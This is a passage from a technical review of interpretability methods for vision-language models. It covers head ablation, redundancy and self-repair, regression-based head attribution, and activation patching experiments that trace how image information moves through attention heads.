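Knockout can also put the model in unnatural states. A head that normally puts most of its weight on the image has to move all of that weight to text tokens, so later layers receive far more of those tokens' values than usual. Knockout also blocks the visual attention sinks, which heads may need for unused weight. Losing these sinks probably explains little of the effect, because Kang and colleagues found that blocking only the visual sinks hardly affected a smaller LLaVA model.

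Zhang and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly, from types on which the models averaged above 80%, so their results may not apply to harder questions. Because they blocked every head in up to nine layers, they can tell roughly where information moves but not which heads move it.

### When the answers get better

Michel and colleagues found early on that removing a head can improve a model. They removed the 96 heads in one part of a translation model one at a time and measured translation quality with a standard score. The intact model scored 36.05. Only eight of the removals changed the score by a statistically significant amount, and four of those raised it. The largest gain was 0.24 and the largest loss was 0.53. With 96 tests at the 1% level, about one significant result would be expected by chance, so some of the gains were probably real.

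A real gain can have several causes. The head may favour wrong answers, like the negative heads that Wang, Hu and Jiang found in V-SEAM. Its removal may shift the model towards an answer that happens to be right more often in the test set, as may have happened with the questions about "both". Or the head may be useful for something that the test doesn't measure.

Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, measured two tasks. They ranked the heads of PaliGemma-3B by their average attention to image tokens and suppressed the highest-ranked ones. The model wrote captions for images and answered the question "How many objects are in the image?" Another vision-language model judged whether each output was accurate:

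| Heads removed | Accurate captions | Accurate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 68% |
| 5 | 81% | 72% |
| 10 | 78% | 72% |
| 20 | 66% | 68% |

Shanbhag and colleagues describe these results as causal evidence that removing the heads makes outputs less accurate. That is reasonable for the captions, because a fall of 17 points on 100–200 images is unlikely to be chance. The falls of 2 and 3 points in the first two steps could easily be chance.

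Accuracy on the question was the same with 20 heads removed as with none. The rise to 72% amounts to between four and eight images, about the size of the sampling error. So the heads may have harmed counting, had no effect on it, or helped too little to detect. Shanbhag and colleagues write that the model gave plausible but visually wrong answers more often after the heads were removed, but the accuracy figures don't show this.

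The counting question may be part of the problem, because it is often unclear what counts as an object in a photo, and a judge could accept several numbers for the same image. A caption usually needs more detail from the picture than a number does, so it may show damage that the answer to the counting question doesn't.

*What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* found that the heads with the most image attention had almost no effect on answers, so the unchanged accuracy in Shanbhag and colleagues' test might reflect how the heads were ranked more than how the model uses the image. Shanbhag and colleagues also don't mention a comparison with random heads. Without one, even the fall in caption quality can't show that these heads matter more than others.

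## Why removing one head often changes little

In Gao and colleagues' tests on VisualBERT, removing a single head usually made very little difference to accuracy. A head may still contribute to the model's answers even if removing it changes little. Suppose a researcher disables a head that attends to the knife and the model still answers "no". Another head may have passed on the same information all along, or a later part of the model may have made up for the loss. Either way, the disabled head could have been doing what its attention map suggested.

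### Two heads that can each do the job

Suppose two heads both pass on the knife's position and the model needs only one of them. The score is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't:

| Heads left intact | Score | Prediction of a linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1.25 |
| First only | 1 | 0.75 |
| Second only | 1 | 0.75 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 |

Removing only the first head leaves the score at 1, so that head's measured importance is 1 − 1 = 0. The same is true of the second head. Removing both heads lowers the score from 1 to 0, even though their individual importances add up to 0.

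An alternative is to use all four cases and fit a linear formula, in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 for an intact head and 0 for a removed one:

$$\hat{s} = b + \theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$$

The average score is 1 with the first head intact and 0.5 without it, so $\theta_1$ is 0.5. By symmetry, $\theta_2$ is also 0.5. The average over all four cases is 0.75, so the intercept $b$ is 0.25.

This fit gives both heads credit, but it predicts an impossible score of 1.25 when both are present. It is off by 0.25 in every row, because a sum can't represent that the second head adds nothing when the first is present. The exact formula is $s = x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$, and the last term is called an interaction.

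### Two rocks and one bottle

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, connects this problem to an old one in theories of causation. According to the counterfactual theory, which the philosopher David Lewis set out in 1973, one event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so its breaking depends on neither throw. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Removing one head applies the same counterfactual test, so it misses redundant heads.

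In a related case, called preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives. Mueller compares Billy's rock to backup heads, which matter only once another head is gone, and argues that researchers using ordinary removal would find the first head and miss only the backup. That is true if the backup makes up for part of the loss, but if it makes up for all of it, removing the first head changes nothing and researchers would miss both.

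Even when we measure logits instead of changed answers, removing one head may make little difference. Two heads may both push a later part of the model towards a ceiling, with either one enough to get it most of the way there. Mueller also argues that missing these heads matters, because if models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, single removals will systematically hide the more redundant kinds.

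Testing combinations of heads would help, but LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 heads, which form 523,776 pairs and far more larger sets. Mueller suggests searching greedily through sets of heads, and adding activity as well as removing it. In the two-head example, restoring one head to a model that lacks both raises the score from 0 to 1, which shows that the head matters.

### Self-repair in language models

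Other parts of a model can also change what they do when one part is removed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in Chinchilla 7B, a text-only model, using 1,209 prompts that test factual recall, such as which sport a person played. They replaced the output of one whole attention layer at a time with that layer's output for other prompts.

One study compared two measures for each layer. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the researchers replace the layer's output and let all later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. This was unexpected, because replacing the output can also disrupt later layers that use it, which should make the total effect at least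 as large.

In some cases, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer after an earlier one was removed, which McGrath and colleagues call the Hydra effect. Late feed-forward blocks, which often lower the top answer's score, lowered it less after the removal. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Chinchilla 7B showed this effect even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. An earlier hypothesis was that models learn such backups from dropout.

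Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit after the removal and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. For example, suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

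Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, though it was usually incomplete. The amount of repair varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes the repair was larger than the loss, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. This is another possible reason why accuracy can rise after a removal.

Some self-repair happens without any other part of the model compensating. Before computing the logits, the model divides the running vector by a measure of its size. Removing a head tends to make the vector smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, which increases the effect of the remaining evidence for the right answer. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they consider the figure only a rough indication. They recommend against zeroing heads because it can change the vector's size considerably.

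### Backups and counterweights

Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the right answer's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.3. A dormant backup may have taken over and added 0.7, in which case the 0.3 drop greatly understates what the head did in the intact model. Or a later component may have been subtracting 0.7 in response to the head's output, and stopped when that output disappeared. If so, 0.3 is a fair measure of the head's net contribution. A single removal can't show which of these happened.

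*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the first situation in GPT-2 small, using the same name-completion task as Li and Janson. Three heads normally supply the name. Its margin over the other name was originally 2.57, and removing all three heads changed that by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

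Gong and colleagues find backups by measuring how much more a head's removal matters once a chosen set of heads is already gone. In the two-head example, removing the second head does no damage while the first is present and 1 unit of damage after the first is gone, so the second head scores 1. In GPT-2 small, this method distinguished the eight backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.941. The best method that used only the intact model reached 0.665, since a fully dormant backup looks like an irrelevant head until the heads it replaces are gone. The result also depended on removing the right three heads first. Other sets of three that did similar damage gave an AUROC of about 0.40, no better than guessing.

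Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue for the second explanation. They point out that removing a component gives only one measurement, which can't distinguish a part that switches on from one that was already responding in proportion. They tested four text-only models that had to judge whether statements were true, and in each model one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. When they weakened and then reversed these neurons' signal in steps, the contributions of 68 of 81 later components changed roughly along a straight line. Of these, 52 were what they call counterweights, which push against the signal and push less as it weakens.

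Ahmad and colleagues also found counterweights among the heads in GPT-2 small's name task, so the two papers describe the same circuit differently. Their main evidence comes from neurons and a single true/false task, so it is unclear how often heads in other tasks act as counterweights.

Parts of a model often seem to oppose each other even when nothing has been removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, in five of seven families of language models, layers partly reverse what the previous layer added. The strength of the correction depends on how much the previous layer adds, so removing that layer's contribution should also remove some of the correction. GPT-2 is not among the five families, so this can't be the whole explanation of self-repair.

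### Redundancy in vision-language models

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) compared removing groups of heads with removing single heads. The models saw recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and had to name the object's usual colour. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, zeroing a group of 21 heads changed 68% of the answers that had been correct. In 85.5% of these cases, removing a single head, whichever it was, would not have changed the answer. In PaliGemma 3B, zeroing a group of eight heads changed 96% of the answers, and the share that no single removal could change was only 35.3%. Removing one particular head changed 58.7% of the answers.

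The figure for Qwen doesn't prove that its heads back each other up. If a model favoured the right answer by a margin of 2.0 and each of 21 heads independently added 0.2 to it, removing any one head wouldn't change the answer, but removing eleven would. Lietzow and colleagues found that removing single heads lowered the margin by 0.2 to 1.7, so the heads were contributing even when the answer stayed the same.

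*Seen but Unsaid* (2026) gives better evidence of alternative routes. It describes training Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B to compare images more accurately, then resetting the attention of certain "comparison heads" to what it was before training. When the training could change other parts of the model, the reset removed only 13–17% of the improvement in Qwen and 2–5% in InternVL. Yet giving the untrained models the new attention of these heads produced a large part of the improvement. After training that targeted the comparison heads, a reset removed 75% of the improvement in Qwen and 37% in InternVL. That reset covered more token positions, so the figures aren't fully comparable, but the models did develop other ways to improve when the training allowed it.

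The caption results from Shanbhag and colleagues are also consistent with heads being redundant. Removing the second ten heads lowered accuracy more than removing the first ten, even though the second ten attended less to the image. The captions became generic once 50 heads were gone. Redundancy would explain why later removals did more harm, since fewer heads remained to compensate, but general damage to the model could also build up this way.

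Researchers can test for general damage by making a change of the same size that is unrelated to what the removed part computed. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) did this for blocks of an image-processing network and found that compensation depended on the content of the removed block, not the size of the change.

### Removing many heads at once

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) carried out the most detailed study of redundancy among heads in visual question answering, *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*. They tested ten models from the LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT, InternVL2.5 and Qwen2-VL families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They always asked "What is the main object in the image?" and told the model to answer in one word. They used 200 photos, each with a single main object that the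 model identified correctly.

To disable a head, they replaced its keys and values for the image tokens with averages from 100 photos, a form of mean ablation. The head could still pass on information from the text, but nothing specific to the photo. They scored each run by the logit of the right answer minus the average logit of the whole vocabulary, rescaled so that the intact model scores 1 and a model with every head disabled scores 0. (They call a fall in this score a "logit difference", but it doesn't compare the answer with a particular rival.)

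Kim and colleagues first disabled one head at a time. In 80% of cases, no head in LLaVA-1.5-7B accounted for more than 5% of the score. This shows that the model rarely depends heavily on any one head, but 5% is a high threshold for a model with 1,024 heads. If they all contributed equally, each would account for about 0.1%, so a head just under the threshold could still matter nearly fifty times as much as the average.

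They then used a method they call head attribution. For each photo, they ran the model 10,000 times with a random 75% of its heads disabled, and fitted the formula

$$\hat{\pi}(x) = b + \sum_n \theta_n x_n,$$

where $\hat{\pi}(x)$ is the predicted score and $x_n$ is 1 if head $n$ is intact and 0 if it is disabled. This is the linear fit from the two-head example, extended to every head in the model. The coefficient $\theta_n$ estimates how much head $n$ contributes.

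Kim and colleagues fitted the formula on 80% of the runs and tested it on the rest. The average $R^2$ was 0.82 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and ranged from 0.77 for InternVL2.5-8B to 0.92 for InternVL2.5-1B. Simply adding up the contributions of the intact heads therefore predicts the score well, at least when most heads are missing.

The two-head example shows why it helps to disable so many heads. If each head is disabled 75% of the time, its fitted coefficient is 0.75, because the other head is usually missing and disabling the remaining one then has its full effect. At 12.5%, the coefficient is 0.125, close to the zero that removing a single head gives. Kim and colleagues tried proportions from 12.5% to 87.5% and found that the method identified important heads more efficiently when they disabled more than half.

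### Faithfulness and completeness

To check the coefficients, Kim and colleagues ranked the heads from most to least important and tested sets from the top of the list in two ways:

- **Faithfulness** is the score when only the chosen heads are intact. A value near 1 means that these heads can produce the model's normal result without the others.
- **Completeness** is the score when only the chosen heads are disabled. A value near 0 means that the remaining heads can't make up for them, so lower is better.

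They counted how many heads it took to get faithfulness above 0.8 and how many it took to get completeness below 0.2. Head attribution needed fewer heads for both than ranking heads randomly, by their attention to the image or by the effect of removing each one alone. The two counts could differ for every method that found important heads well, and head attribution needed many more heads for completeness than for faithfulness. The gap was wider in larger models.

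*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) helps to explain this gap by describing three ways in which parts of a model can combine. Here they are for two heads, with the linear fit again using all four cases equally:

| How the heads combine | Score with both, one or neither | Loss from removing one | Fitted coefficient of each head | Heads needed for faithfulness | Heads needed for completeness |
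|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough (OR) | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Contributions add up (ADDER) | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Both are necessary (AND) | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

If either of two heads is enough, keeping one preserves the full score, but a researcher has to disable both to lower it. Completeness therefore requires more heads than faithfulness in a model with a lot of redundancy.

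If contributions added up, the two counts would be equal for any number of heads, because removing a set that scores 0.8 alone would leave a score of 0.2. The gap Kim and colleagues found is therefore good evidence of redundancy. It also means their linear formula can't be accurate for every combination of heads, however well it fits the runs they sampled.

### Which heads matter, and where they attend

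The important heads were mostly in the middle and later layers. Some contributed for nearly every photo, while others contributed only for certain objects. Similar heads were important for photos of the same kind of object, even when the object's size and position varied, and the pattern was much the same for sketches and clip art. Rewording the question in nine ways also made little difference to the coefficients in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

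Kim and colleagues found no significant correlation between a head's regression coefficient and how much it attended to the image. In the LLaVA models, for example, heads in early layers attended strongly to the image but contributed little to the answer. This agrees with the blocking experiment in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, so the result doesn't seem to depend on the regression.

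Attention was a better guide to which parts of the photo mattered when the attention map gave more weight to the important heads. The researchers repeated the attribution procedure for image tokens, disabling 75% of the tokens at random, and compared the results with this weighted map. The correlation was 0.70 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Even so, many tokens with high attention contributed almost nothing, and some of these were probably attention sinks.

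They also traced which text tokens receive the image information. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, it went to the last few tokens of the prompt, which mark the start of the model's reply, and very little went to the words of the question. Keeping only the routes to those last tokens preserved about 98% of the score that the important heads produced. This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that image information in LLaVA-1.5-13b passes mainly through the question tokens. One possible reason is that Zhang and colleagues asked about particular objects, while "What is the main object in the image?" doesn't specify an object for the model to find.

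### What head attribution leaves open

A coefficient doesn't show how a head works with others. In the table above, each head gets 0.5 whether it is redundant, independent or useless without its partner. The coefficient also depends on the proportion of heads disabled. With 75% disabled, each head would get 0.75 if either head is enough but 0.25 if both are necessary, so redundant heads would score higher than heads that depend on each other.

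The high $R^2$ also comes entirely from runs with about a quarter of the heads intact, so it is weak evidence of how well the formula describes the model in normal use. In the two-head example where either head is enough, the formula fitted with 75% of heads disabled predicts a score of 1.56 for the intact model, but the true score is 1.

The method is also slow, taking about 0.81 hours per photo for LLaVA-1.5-7B on one graphics processor, or about 160 hours for 200 photos. Gong and colleagues' test for backups would need about 2,000 runs per photo for a model of this size, instead of 10,000, but researchers must choose which heads to remove first.

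Kim and colleagues tested only one easy task, and only on photos where the model was right. They note that the findings may not apply to reasoning or to locating objects. To answer "Is the knife in the top part of the photo?", the model has to find the knife's position as well as recognise it, and the heads that do one may not do the other.

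## Copying a head's activity from one run to another

Activation patching is better suited than disabling a head to testing what information the head passes on. The researcher replaces the head's output with its output from another run, then checks whether the answer changes as expected given the copied information. Disabling the head can only show that the answer gets worse without it.

### One patch, step by step

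Suppose a model is asked "Is the knife in the top part of the photo?" about two photos, one with the knife near the top and one with it near the bottom.

1. Run the model on the first photo and record the output of every head at every token. This is the source run, and the answer is "yes".
2. Run the model on the second photo with the same question. This is the target run, and the answer is "no".
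3. Run the second photo again, but replace one head's output with the recorded one. Earlier layers are unaffected, and later layers respond to the new value.
4. Compare the scores for "yes" and "no" with those from the two unpatched runs.
5. Repeat for the next head.

Each recorded value has to go to the matching token, so the two prompts need the same number of tokens and the two images the same number of patches.

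The usual summary is the recovery score. In the form that Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026), in *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, use for questions about left and right, it is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{target}}}{LD_{\text{source}} - LD_{\text{target}}},$$

where $LD$ is the logit of the source's answer minus the logit of the target's answer. If "yes" leads by 3.0 in the source run and trails by 3.0 in the target run, the two values are 3.0 and −3.0. Suppose that copying one head's output changes the target's value to −1.5. The recovery is then (−1.5 + 3.0) / (3.0 + 3.0) = 0.25, so this head's output moved the model a quarter of the way from one answer to the other. A score of 0 means no effect, and a negative score means that the patch made the model favour "no" even more.

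The model still answers "no" after this patch. With probabilities in place of logit differences, the formula would give only 0.15.

### Restoring a bad run and corrupting a good one

Many experiments copy a value from a run in which the model answers correctly into one in which the researcher has spoiled the input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to the method, explains that this tests whether the value is sufficient to restore the answer. Copying from the spoiled run into the good one tests whether the original value was necessary.

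Restoring a head and corrupting it can lead to different conclusions about whether it matters. If two heads are redundant, restoring either one brings back the answer, but corrupting only one changes nothing. If both heads are necessary, restoring only one doesn't bring back the answer, but corrupting either one changes it.

With two valid photos, copying a head's output from the run on the first knife photo into the run on the second tests whether that output is enough to produce "yes" there. The same patch also tests whether "no" depended on the output it replaced.

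"Sufficient" here means only that copying the head's output into the target run is enough to change the answer. This result doesn't show that the head could answer the question alone, because the target run still supplies the question, the other objects and everything else that the two runs share.

### From noise to matching pictures

Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) adapted the method to vision-language models in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*. They used BLIP, an older model in which a question encoder reads the image through cross-attention and passes the result to an answer decoder. They corrupted the input by multiplying the image's vectors by random noise. They then restored the running vector of one token at one layer and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned.

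Palit and colleagues tested 200 questions about colour, such as "What is the color of the animal?", because BLIP answered 80% of these correctly. Restoring activity made much difference only in the final layer of the question encoder and the last three layers of the decoder. They suggested that the model might not use the image until the end, or that the final layers might override what earlier layers had contributed. They also wrote that the role of the noise level was unclear, since more noise did not always do more damage.

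Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, replaced the noise with a second, meaningful picture. One pair shows a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass, and the model has to choose between "puppy" and "goat". Other pairs show faces with different expressions or objects in different states. When they tested BLIP with these pairs, early and middle layers had clear effects, especially in the feed-forward networks, whereas with noise only the last layer stood out.

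Besides making the image unlike anything in the training data, noise poses a vaguer question. Recovery from noise shows that a part helps the model cope with a damaged image, while recovery between a puppy and a goat shows that it carries something that distinguishes the two. Golovanevsky and colleagues partly judged the new method better because it agreed with earlier findings about middle layers, which is not independent proof. But pictures edited by an image generator gave similar results to the pairs of real photos, so the pattern doesn't depend on one way of making pairs. (V-SEAM later used edited pictures in a similar way to locate layers.)

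Golovanevsky and colleagues also patched individual heads and looked for ones with unusually large effects on every task, whether they had changed the picture or the text. They found three in BLIP and seven in LLaVA-1.5-7B, then inspected their attention maps. One BLIP head linked words to the matching parts of the image, and another attended away from the named object. The LLaVA heads mostly spread attention away from a few very bright, uninformative patches. The researchers concluded that the LLaVA heads, unlike BLIP's, do not link words to image regions.

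The patching supports the claim that these heads affect the answer, but their proposed functions were inferred by looking at attention maps. For LLaVA, the maps show attention from a token just before the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that image information in LLaVA mostly enters through the question tokens, so heads that link words to image regions may do so at those tokens, which these maps would not show.

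### A pair in which each kind of information gives a different answer

Recovery measures how far the answer moved, but not whether the head passed on the answer itself, where to look or what to look for. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) designed pairs of inputs to distinguish these. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of four panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and asked, for example, "What is the letter inside the star?"

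The source and target differ in both the picture and the question. The same four shapes appear in a different order, all eight letters are different, and the questions name different shapes. This is an invented pair that follows their rules:

| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Panel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source, which asks about the heart | circle, B | square, F | heart, **D** | star, M |
| Target, which asks about the star | star, **T** | heart, **P** | circle, **K** | square, **R** |

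Without a patch, the source's answer is D and the target's is T. After a patch, the target's answer reveals what the copied activity contained:

| What the patch moved | How the target then gets its answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | Finds the star in its own picture | T |
| The source's finished answer | Repeats the source's letter | D |
| The source's request | Looks for a heart in its own picture, in panel 2 | P |
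| The source's layout | Takes the star to be in panel 4, as in the source | R |
| The source's pointer | Looks in panel 3, where the source found its answer | K |

A pointer here is information about which panel to read, without the letter in that panel. K is informative because it answers neither question, and the model can only produce it by combining the location from the source run with the picture from the target run.

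Gandikota and colleagues first copied the whole running vector of the last token, the colon after "Answer", one layer at a time. Up to layer 20, the target run kept its own letter in at least 99.6% of cases. In layers 23–29 it mostly answered K, peaking at 78.6% at layer 24, and from layer 30 it answered D in at least 95% of cases. So this token first holds a location and later a letter. If they had recorded only whether the answer changed, layers 24 and 30 would have looked much the same.

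### Binding heads

Patching each text token in turn showed that the word for the shape also carries the pointer, a few layers earlier than the colon does. To find the heads responsible, Gandikota and colleagues patched the output of each of the model's 1,152 heads at that word and ranked the heads by how much the patch raised the logit of K compared with T.

Each step used a separate set of pairs. The researchers ranked the heads on 200 discovery pairs. They then patched the top 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 heads together on 100 validation pairs, and chose the smallest number that moved the answer at least 80% of the time. The reported results come from 500 held-out pairs. The separation matters because the best 16 heads out of 1,152 will include some that did well by luck on the pairs used to find them.

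The search selected 16 heads in layers 15–21. Copying their outputs changed the target's answer to K in 85.9% of held-out cases, compared with at most 0.1% for 16 random heads from the same layers. Gandikota and colleagues call them binding heads because they connect the word in the question to a place in the picture.

They then took the heads apart by copying their queries and keys separately:

| What they copied at the shape word | Heads | Predicted answer | Share of cases |
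|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 8 | P | 81.0% |
| Image keys | 8 | R | 83.1% |
| Queries and image keys | 10 | K | 95.0% |

In the example, the source's query is for a heart and the target's is for a star. Copying only the source's query matches "heart" against the target's keys, which leads to panel 2 and the answer P. Copying only the source's keys matches "star" against the source's layout, which leads to panel 4 and the answer R. Copying both matches "heart" against the source's layout, which leads to panel 3 and the answer K.

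When the binding heads read the source's image values instead, the answer stayed the same in 95.4% of cases. Those values contain the source's letters, so these heads evidently pass on the shape's location rather than the letters inside it.

The separation isn't perfect, since copying the queries gave K instead of P in 8.1% of cases. Some later binding heads compute their queries from a running vector that already contains part of the pointer, so copying the query also copies some of the location.

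Copying the outputs of the same heads, without a new search, also moved the pointer when the question named something other than a shape. It did so in 96.9% of cases both when the question named a colour, such as "the red circle", and when it named a drawn object, such as a cat. These heads are therefore unlikely to respond only to a few words for shapes.

### Relay heads

The pointer forms at the shape word, but the model produces its answer at the colon, eight tokens later. Gandikota and colleagues therefore looked for heads at the colon that copy the pointer there. They found 16, mostly in layers 19–23, and called them relay heads. When these heads read the source's values from the shape word and the tokens after it, the answer changed to K in 87.5% of cases.

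The source's values also contain other information, so that result alone doesn't show that the relay heads carry what the binding heads wrote. To check, Gandikota and colleagues made an intermediate run on the target, in which only the binding heads' outputs came from the source. They then gave the relay heads the values from this intermediate run in an otherwise unedited target run. The answer was K in 89.0% of cases, slightly more often than with the original binding patch. In the opposite test, they kept the binding patch but gave the relay heads the target's original values, and the answer went back to T in 99.8% of cases.

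These two tests are the study's best evidence that one group of heads passes information to another. If the two groups affected the answer independently, restoring the relay heads' values would not have cancelled the effect of the binding heads so completely.

A third group, of 32 heads, reads the letter. Copying these heads' queries at the colon changed the answer to K in 74.0% of cases. Letting them read the source's image values made the model give the letter that the source image has in the target's panel in 93.7% of cases. So in this task, the location reaches the last token through the question, while the last token can read the letter directly from the image. Different parts of the image information can take different routes, so asking whether it takes one route or the other may be too simple.

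### A count, a set or a position

The same kind of pair can test rival ideas about what a single token contains. When several panels match, as in "What is the letter inside each heart?", the model lists the letters from left to right and has to track how far it has got. It might store how many letters it has written, which panels it has used, or the last position it reached.

Gandikota and colleagues used a source run in which the model had just written letters from panels 2 and 4. They copied the running vector of the comma after the second letter into a target run, where the model had written nothing and the hearts were in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6. If the vector holds a count of two, the model should skip two hearts and answer from panel 3. If it holds the set of used panels, the model should start with panel 1, which isn't in the set. If it holds a position, the model should continue after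 panel 4 and answer from panel 6.

At layers 13–18, the target behaved as the count predicts in 78–91% of cases. At layer 20, it answered from panel 6 in 98.4% of cases. The model therefore seems to compute a count first and then a position. The idea of a set predicts an answer from panel 1, but the target would also have given that answer if the patch had done nothing. The experiment therefore could not have confirmed the idea of a set, but it does rule it out at layer 20.

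The binding heads help set this position. In another test, the last letter the model had written was one panel further right in the source picture. When the 16 binding heads used that picture's keys at the written letter, the model skipped a panel in 84.2% of cases. It never skipped one when random heads were used instead.

### Enough to move the answer, but not always needed

The binding heads can reliably redirect the model, but in most cases it doesn't depend on them to answer correctly. Gandikota and colleagues blocked the 16 binding heads and two closely related ones from attending to the image from the shape word, and the 8B model still gave the right answer in 84.9% of cases. Blocking every head at that word lowered this to 40.4%.

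They repeated the search in three other sizes of Qwen3-VL. Copying worked about equally well in all four models, but blocking had very different effects:

| Model | Copying the binding heads' outputs gives K | Right answers with binding heads blocked from the image | Copying the relay heads' values gives K | Right answers with relay heads blocked from the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 86.0% | 12.0% | 84.5% | 3.0% |
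| 4B | 93.5% | 57.5% | 95.5% | 28.0% |
| 8B | 85.9% | 84.9% | 89.0% | 7.8% |
| 32B | 87.0% | 100.0% | 84.0% | 100.0% |

With nothing blocked, the models answered 93–100% of these questions correctly. The 2B model clearly needs both groups of heads. The 32B model needs neither, although copying their activity still changes its answer. This could be because the model has a backup that matters only when these heads are blocked, or because it has a parallel signal that is enough by itself but too weak to outweigh a wrong pointer from the patched heads.

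Blocking the 32 heads that read letters from the image left 88.2% of the 8B model's answers correct, because the tokens between the shape word and the colon had already read the letter. Blocking only those tokens from the image left 96.4% of answers correct, but blocking them together with the reading heads left 2.6%. A new search with the reading heads blocked found no other heads at the colon that could take over, so testing only the heads at that last token would have missed the backup.

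### Heads that attention rankings miss

Gandikota and Bau's gaze score ranks heads by how much attention the last token gives to the panel in question. Gandikota and colleagues checked how many of the heads they had found by patching were in the top 100 of that earlier ranking:

| Heads found by patching | Number of heads | In the top 100 by gaze score | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding heads and two related heads | 18 | 3 | 1.6 |
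| Relay heads | 16 | 4 | 1.4 |
| Heads that read the letter | 32 | 23 | 2.8 |

The ranking identifies most of the heads that read the letter but few of those that determine where to read. This is only partly because the original ranking was computed on comic strips. Even when Gandikota and colleagues recomputed the gaze score on their own task, the top 100 heads included only six of the 18 binding and related heads and three of the 16 relay heads.

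On questions with several matching panels, the binding heads put about 80% of their image attention on those panels. But they do so from the shape word, while the gaze score measures attention from the last token, so the score doesn't capture it. The relay heads collect the pointer from text tokens, so a score based on image attention is unlikely to find them. A ranking based on attention from the shape word might well find the binding heads, but a researcher would first have to know to measure attention from that word.

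Patching also found heads for the reading step more effectively than gaze scores did. When the 32 heads found by patching read the source's image values, the model answered with the source's letter in 93.7% of cases. With the top 32 heads by gaze score on the same task, it did so in 64.8% of cases, and it took the top 100 to reach 93.4%. The comparison is reasonably fair because Gandikota and colleagues selected their 32 heads by copying queries, not by this test.

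### Left and right, above and below

Stöhr and colleagues used a simpler pair of runs to study spatial relations, which are closer to the question about the knife. Both runs use the same question, such as "Is the dog above or below the table?", but the two objects swap places between the pictures. The pictures are flat coloured shapes, computer-rendered scenes and photographs of objects such as food and furniture.

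They patched every head in Gemma3-4B, Ministral3-3B and InternVL3.5-4B, including those in the image encoder. Each picture in a pair served once as the source and once as the target, so a head that simply favours "above" would show no gain on average. They used only pairs where the model answered correctly for both pictures.

No single head in the image encoder had much effect. The highest recovery was about 0.025 in Ministral and InternVL and 0.05 in Gemma, excluding Gemma's results for front and behind, where its answers were no better than chance. But when Stöhr and colleagues copied the encoder's entire final output, recovery was 0.98–1.0.

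The second result is almost guaranteed because the question is the same in both runs. Once the language model receives all the source's image vectors, its input is practically the same as in the source run. The check is still useful, because someone who saw only the scores for single heads might conclude that the encoder contributes nothing. An object's position is spread over many image tokens, and patching a head changes only one part of each token's vector, while the rest still describes the target's picture.

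In the language model, a few heads in the middle and later layers had much larger effects. The highest recovery was 1.0 in Gemma, which has 272 heads in its language model, so one head could switch the answer completely. The highest was 0.32 in Ministral, which has 832 heads in its language model, and 0.26 in InternVL, which has 1,152. In each model, five or six heads were among the ten strongest for all three kinds of relation.

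Stöhr and colleagues then replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring heads with averages. Replacing a median of 1 head in Gemma, 7 in Ministral and 12 in InternVL (about 1% of the heads or less) removed at least 90% of the logit difference between the right answer and its opposite. However, when they kept only the top-ranked heads and replaced all the others, the logit difference stayed near zero. They had to keep at least 71% of the heads to recover half of it.

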